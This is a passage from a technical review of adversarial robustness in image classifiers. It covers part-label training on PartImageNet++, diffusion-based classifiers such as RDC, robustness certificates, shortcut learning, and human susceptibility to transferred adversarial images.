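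Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is predicted to level off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Getting close to that would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors. The group's best network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

That forecast extends the curve by a factor of roughly a billion beyond the data, which come from one family of networks. Wu and colleagues' transformer trained on about as many examples as Bartoldson's best network and was 1.3 points more robust, so changing the architecture can shift the curve. I would trust the formula much more for deciding how to split a budget than for predicting a ceiling.

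The ceiling may also be partly due to the attacks, because a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to make people see a tiny picture of a horse as another animal. Bartoldson's group showed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network to three of the group's members and to GPT-4. They counted 727 as invalid because too few of the four could name the original class. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%.

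### Drawing the parts of 1,000 kinds of object

Researchers who had worked on ROCK made PartImageNet++, which has 100 annotated images for each ImageNet class, 100,000 in all, with 406,364 hand-drawn part outlines. For 90 of the classes, they reused outlines from an older dataset of mostly animals. For the other 910, fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours drawing new ones.

Many of the part lists came from the Wikidata knowledge base, such as a handle, a striker and a hammerhead for a hammer. Where Wikidata had no list, volunteers named the parts they considered important for recognising the object. A head, body, feet and tail were enough for most four-legged animals, but a ram also needed horns. A flatworm has no obvious parts, so the annotators outlined the whole animal and counted that as one part. The complete collection has about 3,300 kinds of part, but 46% of the images have only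 one or two outlines.

To control quality, the group had one person annotate all the images in each class. Inspectors checked ten images per class, and if two broke the rules, the annotators redid the whole class.

The group trained a segmentation network on the hand-drawn outlines and used it to label ImageNet's other training images, about 1.2 million of them. The network sometimes gave an object another object's parts, such as a bird's head on a cat. The class of every training image is already known, so the group excluded any part that didn't belong to that class. This filter raised the network's average precision, a standard score for predicted outlines, from 37.2 to 40.7 out of 100.

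### A network that learns parts and then discards them

With 3,300 kinds of part, the part maps that ROCK and Sitawarin's main models rely on would become very large, and the network that reads them would need many more parameters. The PartImageNet++ group instead used the part labels only to train the middle of an ordinary ResNet-50:

1. The image passes through the network, whose last three stages produce grids of 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 squares.
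2. Small extra layers predict which part, if any, each square of each grid shows. Information from the coarser grids also flows into the predictions for the finer ones.
3. PGD looks for the perturbation that most increases the classification loss, ignoring the parts.
4. The computer updates the weights on the attacked images to reduce the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{parts}}$$

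Here $L_{\text{parts}}$ is the average error of the part predictions over the three grids, and the group set $\lambda$ to 1. After training, they removed the extra layers, which left a ResNet-50 with the usual 25.6 million parameters.

The result is easier to trust than ROCK's because the finished network has no link check or other step that blocks gradients, so AutoAttack should work as well on it as on any ResNet. But the design weakens the connection to Biederman's theory, because nothing forces the network to use the parts when it classifies the object.

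### One percentage point

The group trained a second ResNet-50 in the same way but without part labels, and ran AutoAttack on 10,000 test images, ten per class. Part labels raised robust accuracy from 38.1% to 39.1% at 4/255, and from 12.6% to 13.6% at 8/255. Clean accuracy rose from 67.1% to 67.8%.

The gain was larger against attacks that neither network was trained on. Under L2 attacks with a limit of 2, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 24.3%. Under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, it rose from 5.0% to 6.2%. Average accuracy across the four kinds of attack rose from 19.3% to 20.8%.

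A score of 38.1% on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, but the group reports only one figure for each network, and retraining a network from a different random start also changes its score. A second experiment makes it less likely that the gain was luck. On 200 classes from ImageNet, part labels raised the robust accuracy of a different network, ResNeXt-50, from 48.0% to 48.9% at 4/255 and from 27.6% to 28.5% at 8/255.

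The group's other experiments on all of ImageNet give more reason for doubt.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No part labels | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| Hand-drawn labels only | 65.5% | 33.0% |
| Hand-drawn and unfiltered machine labels | 67.8% | 38.8% |
| Hand-drawn and filtered machine labels | 67.8% | 39.1% |
| The same labels, coarsest grid only | 67.3% | 36.9% |
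| The same labels, two coarsest grids | 67.6% | 37.1% |
| The same labels, three grids, no flow from coarse to fine | 67.4% | 36.9% |
| The same labels, two-stage model | 67.3% | 38.7% |

The network scored five points lower when trained with hand-drawn labels alone. The group suspects that it overfitted to the annotated images, which are only about 8% of the training set. Small improvements in label quality seem to matter much less than the share of images labeled, since the filter added only 0.3 points.

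Three designs that used all the part labels were less robust than the network that used none. If correct part labels were valuable in themselves, they should have helped in every design. The gain appeared only in one arrangement of layers and, to a smaller extent, in the two-stage model, which has 60.9 million parameters and more than twice the capacity of the plain network. If the group chose the final design by its score on the same test images, some of its one-point lead is a selection effect.

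### Do the parts matter, or only the outline?

Any part label also gives the network the object's location. To separate information about parts from information about location, the group replaced the part labels with outlines of whole objects and kept everything else the same.

| Extra labels | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L1 | L2 | Average of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 38.1% | 5.0% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
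| Outlines of whole objects | 67.5% | 37.3% | 6.0% | 23.6% | 22.3% |
| Parts | 67.8% | 39.1% | 6.2% | 24.3% | 23.2% |

Outlines alone account for 2.0 of the 2.7 points that parts gained over the first row under L2 attacks, and for 1.0 of the 1.2 points under L1 attacks. So most of the benefit against unfamiliar attacks comes from learning which pixels belong to the object. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* concludes that detailed part labels are critical, but it compares only the last two rows.

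Under the attack used in training, however, outlines lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and parts raised it by 1.0. This is the best evidence that parts add something beyond outlines, although differences this small are close to the noise. The group had also designed the arrangement of layers for parts, and another arrangement might have suited outlines better.

Sitawarin's group also found that outlines did nearly as well as parts. Neither group tried bounding boxes or random pieces of the object. The closest test is the version of ROCK that used regions found by an algorithm, but it had no adversarial training, so it doesn't show what such regions would add to adversarial training.

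### Why finer labels might help

*Feature Averaging* gives a theoretical reason to expect more detailed labels to help. Its setting is close to that of Vardi's group, but with $k$ clusters of examples instead of single examples. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are at right angles in $d$ dimensions, each at distance $\sqrt d$ from the origin. Each of the two classes consists of several clusters, much as the class "dog" consists of many breeds. A two-layer network could use one neuron per cluster, but the theorem shows that gradient descent makes each neuron respond to an average of the cluster centres.

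A linear classifier is enough to see why averaging is dangerous. Let $w$ be the sum of the centres in one class minus the sum of those in the other. An example at the centre $\mu_1$ has a score of $w \cdot \mu_1 = d$, and $w$ has length $\sqrt{kd}$, so the distance to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

With 3,072 dimensions and 16 clusters, this distance is about 14. The halfway point between two cluster centres is about 39 from each, so a much more robust classifier is possible. The best attack, of the kind Vardi's group found, takes a small step towards every cluster of the wrong class and away from every cluster of the right one.

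The theory's remedy is to train the network to predict the cluster and then infer the class from it. The theorem shows that a network trained on cluster labels resists perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, so having many clusters no longer reduces its robustness. The group also reports that finer labels improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with ordinary training, and cites part-based models as further support.

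But clusters aren't much like parts, because each example in the theory belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas a photograph of a dog shows its head, body and feet together. Breed labels would fit the theory better than part labels. The theory also predicts a gain even without adversarial training, but Sitawarin's part models had no robustness at 8/255 without it. And it doesn't explain why the same part labels help in one arrangement of layers and hurt in another.

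One result is consistent with the theory but could have other explanations. The PartImageNet++ group tested a version of their network, trained on all 1,000 classes at 8/255, on the 11 broad classes that Sitawarin's group had used. It reached a robust accuracy of 43.7%, compared with 39.4% for Sitawarin's model. Its training classes were much finer than "bird" or "reptile", but it had also been trained on far more images, and the group warns against a direct comparison.

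### What else buys a percentage point?

The next table compares the gain from part labels with the gains from other changes. The ImageNet rows use a perturbation limit of 4/255 and the CIFAR-10 rows use 8/255. The comparison is rough because PGD gives somewhat higher accuracy figures than AutoAttack, and a point may be harder to gain from 71% than from 38%.

| Change | Test | Before | After | Gain |
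|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part labels for a ResNet-50 | ImageNet, AutoAttack | 38.1% | 39.1% | 1.0 |
| Better training settings for a ResNet-50 | ImageNet, AutoAttack | 36.6% | 38.1% | 1.5 |
| More varied images, same amount of training | ImageNet, PGD | 55.0% | 56.1% | 1.1 |
| Larger transformer | ImageNet, PGD | 53.0% | 55.0% | 2.0 |
| Longer training on the more varied images | ImageNet, PGD | 56.1% | 58.3% | 2.2 |
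| Larger transformer | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 71.3% | 72.2% | 0.9 |
| Three times as much training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 71.3% | 72.5% | 1.2 |
| Generated images | CIFAR-10, PGD | 56.9% | 73.8% | 16.9 |

The second row compares the PartImageNet++ group's network, trained without part labels, to the best earlier ResNet-50 at 4/255. The group's changes to the training settings improved robustness more than the part labels did.

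On ImageNet, part labels added a point, which is less than the gain from doubling the computation through longer training (fifth row). Wang and colleagues got a far larger gain by combining a larger transformer, web images and longer training, which raised accuracy under PGD from 53.0% to 68.2% with about 50 times the computation.

Some of the apparent benefit of more data in the third row might come from better labels. The more varied images came from ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million pictures in 19,000 classes, so they also had finer labels. The web images had captions, which carry more information than a class name. But changing the labels can help even without adding information. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, raised a CIFAR-10 transformer's robust accuracy from 70.5% to 71.1%.

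Part labels have a practical advantage over a larger network because they add no computation when the finished network runs. The gain from parts might also add to the gains from scale, but the group tested its design only on networks of about 25 million parameters. A network trained on a billion captioned images may already have learned whatever the part labels would provide.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

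The existing comparisons leave three explanations open: the network benefits from knowing real parts, from any detailed task that makes it attend to the object, or from finer labels that keep it from averaging different kinds of object together. Someone could distinguish them by training the same ResNet-50 with different extra labels:

- the real parts;
- the same objects cut into random pieces, with the same number and sizes as the real parts;
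- the real part outlines, with the names shuffled separately in each image;
- outlines of whole objects;
- finer class names, such as the variety of bird or the model of car, without any location.

If the benefit comes from real parts, the first version should beat all the others. If any detailed task is enough, random pieces should work equally well. Shuffled names would show whether the benefit depends on what each part is or only on where the boundaries between parts lie. The averaging theory favours the finer class names and predicts that they will help even without adversarial training.

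Each version would need its own search for the best arrangement of layers, using images not used in the final test, because the arrangement alone changed robust accuracy by more than two points. Each would also need several training runs from different random starts, since the effect in question is about one point. One run takes 80 passes through ImageNet on eight ordinary graphics cards, so a university laboratory could easily afford five versions with five runs each. The random pieces would be the most informative place to start, because a computer can draw them for free.

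## Does a better generative model make a more robust classifier?

Diffusion models already help robustness indirectly, by supplying extra images for adversarial training. A more direct approach is to use the diffusion model itself as the classifier. Generative classifiers did poorly on photographs when Fetaya and colleagues tested them in 2019, but those classifiers used flow models, and diffusion models generate photographs much better. If the earlier classifiers failed because they modelled images badly, classifiers built on diffusion models should do better.

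### Naming an image by removing noise

Many diffusion models accept a class label as an extra input, so that a user can request a picture of a cat. The same model can classify a picture in four steps:

1. Add a known amount of random noise to the picture.
2. Run the model once for each class, with that class as the label, to predict the noise.
3. Measure how far each prediction is from the noise actually added.
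4. Repeat at many noise levels, average the errors for each class, and choose the class with the smallest average.

If $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ the added noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's prediction, then

$$L_y = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon\|_2^2\Big], \qquad p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-L_y}}{\sum_c e^{-L_c}}$$

The weights $w_t$ determine how much each noise level counts. With suitable weights, $-L_y$ plus a constant is a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid y)$. If the bound is equally tight for every class and the classes are equally common, the second formula is Bayes' rule.

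Here is an example with three classes and invented errors:

| Noise level | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Lorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Medium | 40 | 42 | 46 |
| High | 60 | 61 | 65 |
| Average | 40 | 41 | 44 |

Only the differences between the averages matter. The average for "dog" is 1 worse than for "cat", and the average for "lorry" is 4 worse, so the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "lorry" are in the ratio $1 : e^{-1} : e^{-4}$, or 72%, 27% and 1%. The label helps the model little at low noise, where the picture is still clear, or at very high noise, where too little of the picture is left.

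### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, built a classifier of this kind from an existing diffusion model and added a cleaning step, which they call likelihood maximisation. Before classifying an image, they change its pixels to lower the model's denoising error. They run the model without a label because they don't know the class yet. In each of five steps, they pick one noise level at random, compute the slope of the error with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels in the direction that lowers the error. No pixel value may end up more than 8/255 from its original value.

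The classifier was tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The last column of the table gives results for an attack that warps the picture by shifting pixels slightly sideways, instead of changing its brightness.

| Model | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
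| SBGC, an earlier generative classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HybViT, an earlier generative classifier | 95.90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
| Diffusion classifier, no cleaning | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Cleaning, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| Cleaning, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

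The last row shows the full system, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). It beat the best adversarially trained network of the time by 4.77 points, or about 24 of the 512 images, and each system's score has a standard error of about two points. Adversarial training has since caught up, and the leader on RobustBench is within half a point of RDC and classifies an image in a single pass.

RDC is attractive mainly because it does well against several kinds of attack without training on any of them. However, Chen and colleagues chose the 8/255 limit on cleaning by testing different limits against attacks of exactly 8/255.

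The warping results look too good, probably because the attack failed for technical reasons. The diffusion classifier without cleaning had the same accuracy before and after the attack, so the attack apparently changed no answers. Some of the 512 images must lie near a boundary between classes, and an effective attack should have moved at least a few of them across it.

RDC also led on two other datasets. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, it classified 53.12% correctly under attack at 8/255, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 images from Restricted ImageNet at 4/255, the figures were 58.40% and 56.64%, a difference of four or five images.

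Running a diffusion model at every noise level is slow. The plain diffusion classifier takes 9.76 seconds per image on one graphics card because it runs the network separately for each class. Chen and colleagues built a version that predicts the noise for all classes in one pass, cutting RDC's time to 1.43 seconds. An adversarially trained network takes about 0.01 seconds. Li and colleagues, who worked on faster purifiers, estimated that RDC needs several hundred times as much computation as their own method.

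### The perfect model that had seen the answers

Chen and colleagues also worked out the best possible diffusion model for a fixed set of images. Given a noisy picture and a class, this model calculates how likely each stored image $x^{(i)}$ of that class is to be the source, and averages the noise that each would imply:

$$\epsilon^*(x_t, t, y) = \sum_i s_i\,\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}}{\sigma_t}$$

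The probabilities $s_i$ add up to 1, $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is the factor that shrinks the image, and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise. A classifier built from this model kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack. The group concluded that accurate modelling leads to robustness, and that their trained model was less robust because it was not yet accurate enough.

But the stored images include the test images, with their correct labels. An attack at 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most 1.7. Suppose the nearest stored image of any other class is at an L2 distance of 8. Then no change smaller than 4 can bring the attacked image closer to an image of another class than to its original, by the same geometry that gave the Analysis by Synthesis model its guarantee. The attack is smaller than that, so looking up the nearest stored image would also score 100%.

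A model that stored only the training images would have to compare each test image with them pixel by pixel, which gets fewer than half of CIFAR-10's test images right. Trained diffusion models are useful because they depart from this optimum and generalise to images they have not stored. The 100% is therefore not necessarily the accuracy a trained model would approach as it improved.

### How well could the attacks see?

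The plain diffusion classifier is easy to attack properly because its gradient is available and barely changes between runs, despite the random noise. Its 35.94% is therefore the most trustworthy of the group's robustness figures.

Cleaning is harder to attack exactly because each of its steps already uses a gradient, so the attack needs second derivatives and a great deal of memory. For the five-step version, the group instead treated cleaning as if it left the image unchanged on the backward pass, and fed the resulting gradients to AutoAttack. They could compute exact gradients only for a version with one cleaning step. Its accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under the approximate one.

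Chen and colleagues take the close agreement as evidence that the approximation is good enough. It supports the approximation for one step, but errors can build up over five. The one-step version was also slightly less robust than the best adversarially trained network, which scored 70.90%. RDC's lead therefore depends on the four extra steps, which the exact attack didn't cover.

Exact gradients can also lack information the attacker needs. Where cleaning shifts a pixel value by the 8/255 limit, the cleaned value is the attacked value plus a constant. The slope there is the same as if cleaning had done nothing, so it doesn't show how to make cleaning shift the value the other way. If many values reach the limit, the exact and approximate attacks will agree because both lack this information.

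The group tried other attacks, but none was stronger. One kept the denoising error low so that cleaning would leave the adversarial image unchanged, and RDC's accuracy under it was 77.54%. Another tried to match the class scores of a real image from a different class. RDC scored 90.04% under that attack, slightly more than on clean images, so the result can't be used to judge robustness. Averaging gradients over 5 or 10 random draws instead of one left accuracy at 68.75%, but this test used only 64 images.

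Work on purifiers gives more reason for caution. Wang and colleagues attacked purifiers through a three-step substitute. They found that ignoring the purifier on the backward pass works well for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely alter an image, but badly for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images a lot. RDC's cleaning alters images less than DiffPure does, so this approximation may work better on RDC.

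Attackers can also make changes outside the usual perturbation budgets. *TARO* (2026) reports that smooth, low-frequency changes reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0% on CIFAR-10. That attack would be worth trying on RDC, because RDC's cleaning can't undo a change larger than 8/255.

### Cleaning with and without randomness

Chen and colleagues tested enough combinations to separate the effect of the cleaning step from that of the classifier. All the diffusion classifiers in this table run the network once per class, which is slower than the 75.67% version but more robust.

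| Step before classification | Ordinary classifier | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 35.94% |
| DiffPure | 53.52% | 69.92% |
| Cleaning, slope averaged over all noise levels | 2.34% | 73.24% |
| Cleaning, one random noise level per step | 71.68% | 80.07% |

The ordinary classifier's accuracy rises from 2.34% to 71.68% when the cleaning step is made more random and nothing else changes. On average, both versions estimate the same slope. The group attributes the gain to randomness smoothing out the small pockets where adversarial examples lie, and argues that the randomness did not hinder their attack. However, the attack ignored the cleaning step on the backward pass. Lee and Kim used better gradients against a purifier that had been tested with an attack of that type, and it lost two-thirds of the accuracy it had kept, so the 71.68% could also fall substantially.

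The figure in the DiffPure row is probably too high as well. The group's stronger attack, which used 200 steps of PGD and exact gradients, reduced the accuracy of DiffPure with an ordinary classifier to 44.53%.

The diffusion classifier depends much less on the cleaning being random. Averaged cleaning, which did almost nothing for the ordinary classifier, roughly doubles the diffusion classifier's accuracy, from 35.94% to 73.24%. This makes sense if the diffusion model's errors are least reliable on unusual images, since cleaning moves an image to where the same model works well. There is no similar reason to expect an ordinary classifier to work better there.

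In an accidental test of the diffusion model's role, the network that handles all classes in one pass was trained to classify directly, with the cross-entropy loss. It reached 82.48% accuracy on clean test images but 0% robust accuracy, and the images it generated now looked like noise. The architecture was the same, so whatever robustness the diffusion classifier has must come from learning to remove noise.

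### A guarantee in place of an attack

A robustness certificate does not depend on how hard an attacker tried. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) derived one for the plain diffusion classifier in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*.

The classifier averages its score over randomly noised copies of the image. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so the average can't change much. Lower noise levels weaken this guarantee because they reduce the overlap.

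For the original classifier, the guaranteed L2 distance averaged 0.0002, 2,500 times smaller than the usual limit of 0.5. When the group dropped the low noise levels, the average rose to 0.156. The proof can't guarantee more than about 0.39, even if the classifier is completely certain. A small guarantee leaves nearly all of the measured robustness unproved, but it doesn't mean that the classifier is fragile.

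To prove more, the group used randomised smoothing. They add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image thousands of times, classify every copy, and take a vote. If the winning class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other class at most $p_B$, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. With 99% and 1%, it is 1.16.

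The base classifier now has to recognise very noisy images. The group adapted the diffusion classifier to do this by having the model first estimate the clean image, then checking which class label best reproduces that estimate at higher noise levels. On CIFAR-10 the adapted version had the following shares of images both correct and certified:

| L2 distance | Adapted diffusion classifier | DensePure, the previous best |
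|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 50.4% |

DensePure removes the noise with a diffusion model and then uses an ordinary classifier, which in this comparison had extra training data. The adapted diffusion classifier also did better on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, certifying 46.3% at a distance of 0.25, compared with 35.4% for DensePure.

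These are the strongest results for diffusion classifiers, because no future attack can overturn them. But they don't confirm RDC's headline figure, because they apply to a different classifier, without RDC's cleaning step, and to much smaller changes than 8/255 allows.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image at the best setting takes 100 million passes through the network, one for each combination of 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes. (The paper gives a figure ten times higher.) At the speed the group measured for the plain diffusion classifier, 100 million passes would take roughly 27 hours on one graphics card. The group describes the benefits as mainly theoretical for now.

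### Classifying with Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, takes a text description instead of a class label, so it can classify a picture by comparing prompts such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) builds a classifier of this kind for CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.0 to remove noise from attacked images when given the correct label, which is a form of adversarial training. The paper reports 82.81% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 86.05% under L2 attacks, both with a limit of 0.05.

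An L-infinity limit of 0.05 is about 13/255, well above the usual 8/255, while an L2 limit of 0.05 is a tenth of the usual 0.5. On a CIFAR-10 image, the first limit allows perturbations up to 55 times as long as the second does. If the larger limit lowers accuracy by only three points more, the attack probably didn't use it effectively.

Weak tests are still common for these models. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) used Square Attack to test a classifier based on Stable Diffusion, but allowed only 50 queries per image. Li and colleagues allowed 5,000 search steps when they tested purifiers.

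An option that needs less compute is to run the diffusion model once and train a small classifier on its internal features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) found that such classifiers have some robustness, but less than adversarial training provides.

### Why likelihood is a poor guide

Fetaya and colleagues found that very little of an image's likelihood under their flow model depends on its class. With ten classes, the model assigns 99.999% probability to the right one if the image is only about 20 bits more probable under that class than under each of the others. Better modelling of grass, sky and fur could raise the image's likelihood by hundreds of bits without increasing this 20-bit difference, which is all an attacker needs to overcome.

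When Chen and colleagues trained their faster network in the usual way, it generated pictures as well as the original diffusion model but was only 60% accurate as a classifier on clean images. The two networks had nearly the same training and validation losses and almost identical FID scores, 3.14 and 3.13. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The new network made nearly the same prediction whatever the label, so the group had to train it to imitate the original model's predictions for each class.

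A more accurate estimate of likelihood doesn't seem to help either. SBGC belongs to the same broad family as diffusion models but computes likelihood by integration instead of using the denoising error, and it had 0% robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared several choices of the weights $w_t$ in their work on certificates. The weights that make the score a true bound on likelihood, and so follow Bayes' rule more closely, gave the worst accuracy, and the weights used in training gave the best.

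In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found no consistent relation between a purifier's FID and its robustness. They also found that purification moves an attacked image further from the original. The standard method increased the L2 distance from about 1.1 to 3.6. Compression did predict robustness. With its random numbers held fixed, the purifier shrank a cloud of nearby images from a radius of 1.0 to 0.24, so it removed most of the difference between an image and its attacked copy. RDC's cleaning step may work the same way, which would be easy to test by measuring its compression.

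The evidence for using likelihood to reject strange images is also discouraging. Chen and colleagues found that their model's likelihood scores poorly distinguished ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from ones with added fog or frost. Yin had concluded in 2022 that existing density models could not give low likelihoods to adversarial inputs, and so turned to adversarial training.

Fetaya and colleagues' flow would have looked very robust if they had tested it only with the gradient-based Carlini-Wagner attack, which succeeded on just 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images when adapted to avoid detection. Their Boundary Attack, also adapted to avoid detection, always succeeded. Running the Boundary Attack on RDC would be a useful addition, because it starts from a photograph of another class, whereas AutoAttack's only gradient-free attack starts from the image under attack.

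### Shortcuts in ordinary photographs

Generative classifiers have a better record when nobody is attacking them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) studied shortcuts, which are clues that usually go with a class but don't define it. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can do well in training by using the background. The test is how well it classifies waterbirds in front of land.

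They trained diffusion models for four image datasets and a language model for a dataset of online comments, all from scratch. The next table gives accuracy on the hardest group or on data from a new source, with accuracy on ordinary test data in brackets. The discriminative figures are the best of four methods, chosen separately for each test.

| Dataset | Task | Best discriminative | Generative |
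|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 32.9% (90.8%) | 79.4% (96.8%) |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | 68.9% (94.1%) | 69.4% (91.2%) |
| Camelyon | Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 78.3% (95.2%) | 90.8% (98.3%) |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | 31.8% (52.1%) | 35.8% (62.8%) |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 58.1% (90.6%) | 61.4% (79.8%) |

The generative classifiers did best under every shift, though only narrowly on CelebA. They lost nearly 11 points on ordinary comments. The diffusion models had 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary network had 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better.

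Li and colleagues think the training objective is responsible. Once an ordinary classifier can get most examples right from the background, its loss is nearly zero and it has little left to learn from them. A generative model also has to account for the bird. They found that the gradients from typical comments soon vanished in a discriminative model but not in a generative one. Training a single model to predict both the text and its class didn't help, so the benefit comes from modelling the text given the class.

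They also studied a simple case with a reliable feature and a shortcut. The reliable feature has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.15. The shortcut has the right sign 90% of the time. Their generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis, weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. If the shortcut takes the values 1 and −1, its mean within a class is 0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 2.2. The reliable feature's weight is $1/0.15^2$, or 44, so the shortcut barely matters. But if the reliable feature's standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight falls to 2.8, and the classifier relies on both features almost equally. In their experiments, the generative classifier then did worse than logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, on both ordinary and shifted data.

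The same rule made Ilyas and colleagues' two-cloud classifier fragile. It helps if the feature that varies least is the shape of a bird, but hurts if that feature is a faint pattern that an attacker can reverse. A classifier's success at avoiding shortcuts is therefore little evidence that it resists attacks, and vice versa.

### Better model, cleaning step or weak attack?

RDC reaches 75.67% accuracy under attack through three gains. Earlier generative classifiers kept at most 8% accuracy, and the plain diffusion classifier kept 36%. This first gain is probably real and comes from scoring an image by how well a model removes noise from it at many noise levels. One cleaning step then raises accuracy to about 70%, even when the attack uses exact gradients. Further cleaning steps add the last six points, but the group could attack those steps only approximately.

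So the cleaning step explains more of the headline figure than anything else. It works through the diffusion model, since the less random version helped only the diffusion classifier, but a better diffusion model wouldn't necessarily work better. The limits of the evaluation are enough to explain RDC's lead over adversarial training, and a stronger attack on the five-step version could reduce the headline figure by much more than that lead.

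Modelling quality has the least support as an explanation. The perfect model had memorised the test images, and two networks that drew equally well differed by more than 30 points in clean accuracy. Replacing DiffPure's diffusion model with the newer one that RDC uses left its robust accuracy at about 43%. Someone could test the idea directly by saving copies of one diffusion model at different stages of training, turning each into a plain diffusion classifier, and attacking them all with exact gradients. If robustness depends on modelling quality, it should keep rising as the model improves.

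Bartoldson and colleagues found that better generative models do improve robustness when they supply images for adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier's internal features to match those of a diffusion model, which improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model, so it needs no more computation than any other network of its size.

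## Is human vision robust for the reasons these proposals assume?

Advocates of parts, part-whole hierarchies and scene inference point to human vision as proof that robust recognition is possible. Their argument holds only if people resist adversarial perturbations, and do so because they use parts, feedback or inference. The first claim is mostly right, with some surprising exceptions, but there is much less evidence for the second.

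### An attack nobody can run on a person

Nobody can compute gradients through a human observer, so a white-box attack on a person is impossible. Researchers instead use transfer attacks, in which they design perturbations to fool neural networks and test whether these also affect people. Transfer attacks can make a vulnerable model look robust, as they did with ROCK.

Query attacks don't help much either. Square Attack can take 5,000 steps on one image. A person answering every two seconds would need nearly three hours, would give only a label each time, and would soon memorize the picture. Measured human robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound, because nobody has tested people with a strong attack.

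### Sixty-three milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to make perturbations as likely as possible to transfer from networks to people. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once. They added a layer in front of some of the networks that blurs the image as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations were large, at 32/255, but people with enough time could still see the original class.

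The 38 participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns shown for 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, are meant to cut off the brain's feedback processing. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture.

In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe the same experiment and reports an error rate four to nine percentage points higher than for the control.

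In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the class the perturbation targeted more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations biased their choices as well as degrading the image.

Elsayed and colleagues suggested two reasons why people with unlimited time are not fooled. Feedback might make them more robust, or they might be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that cannot be found using ordinary networks. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but its results fit the first poorly. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two networks that were not used to make them. When people faced the same kind of transfer attack, with masks limiting their feedback, their errors rose by less than ten percentage points.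 They seem to have kept most of their resistance despite the masks, though masks may not stop all feedback.

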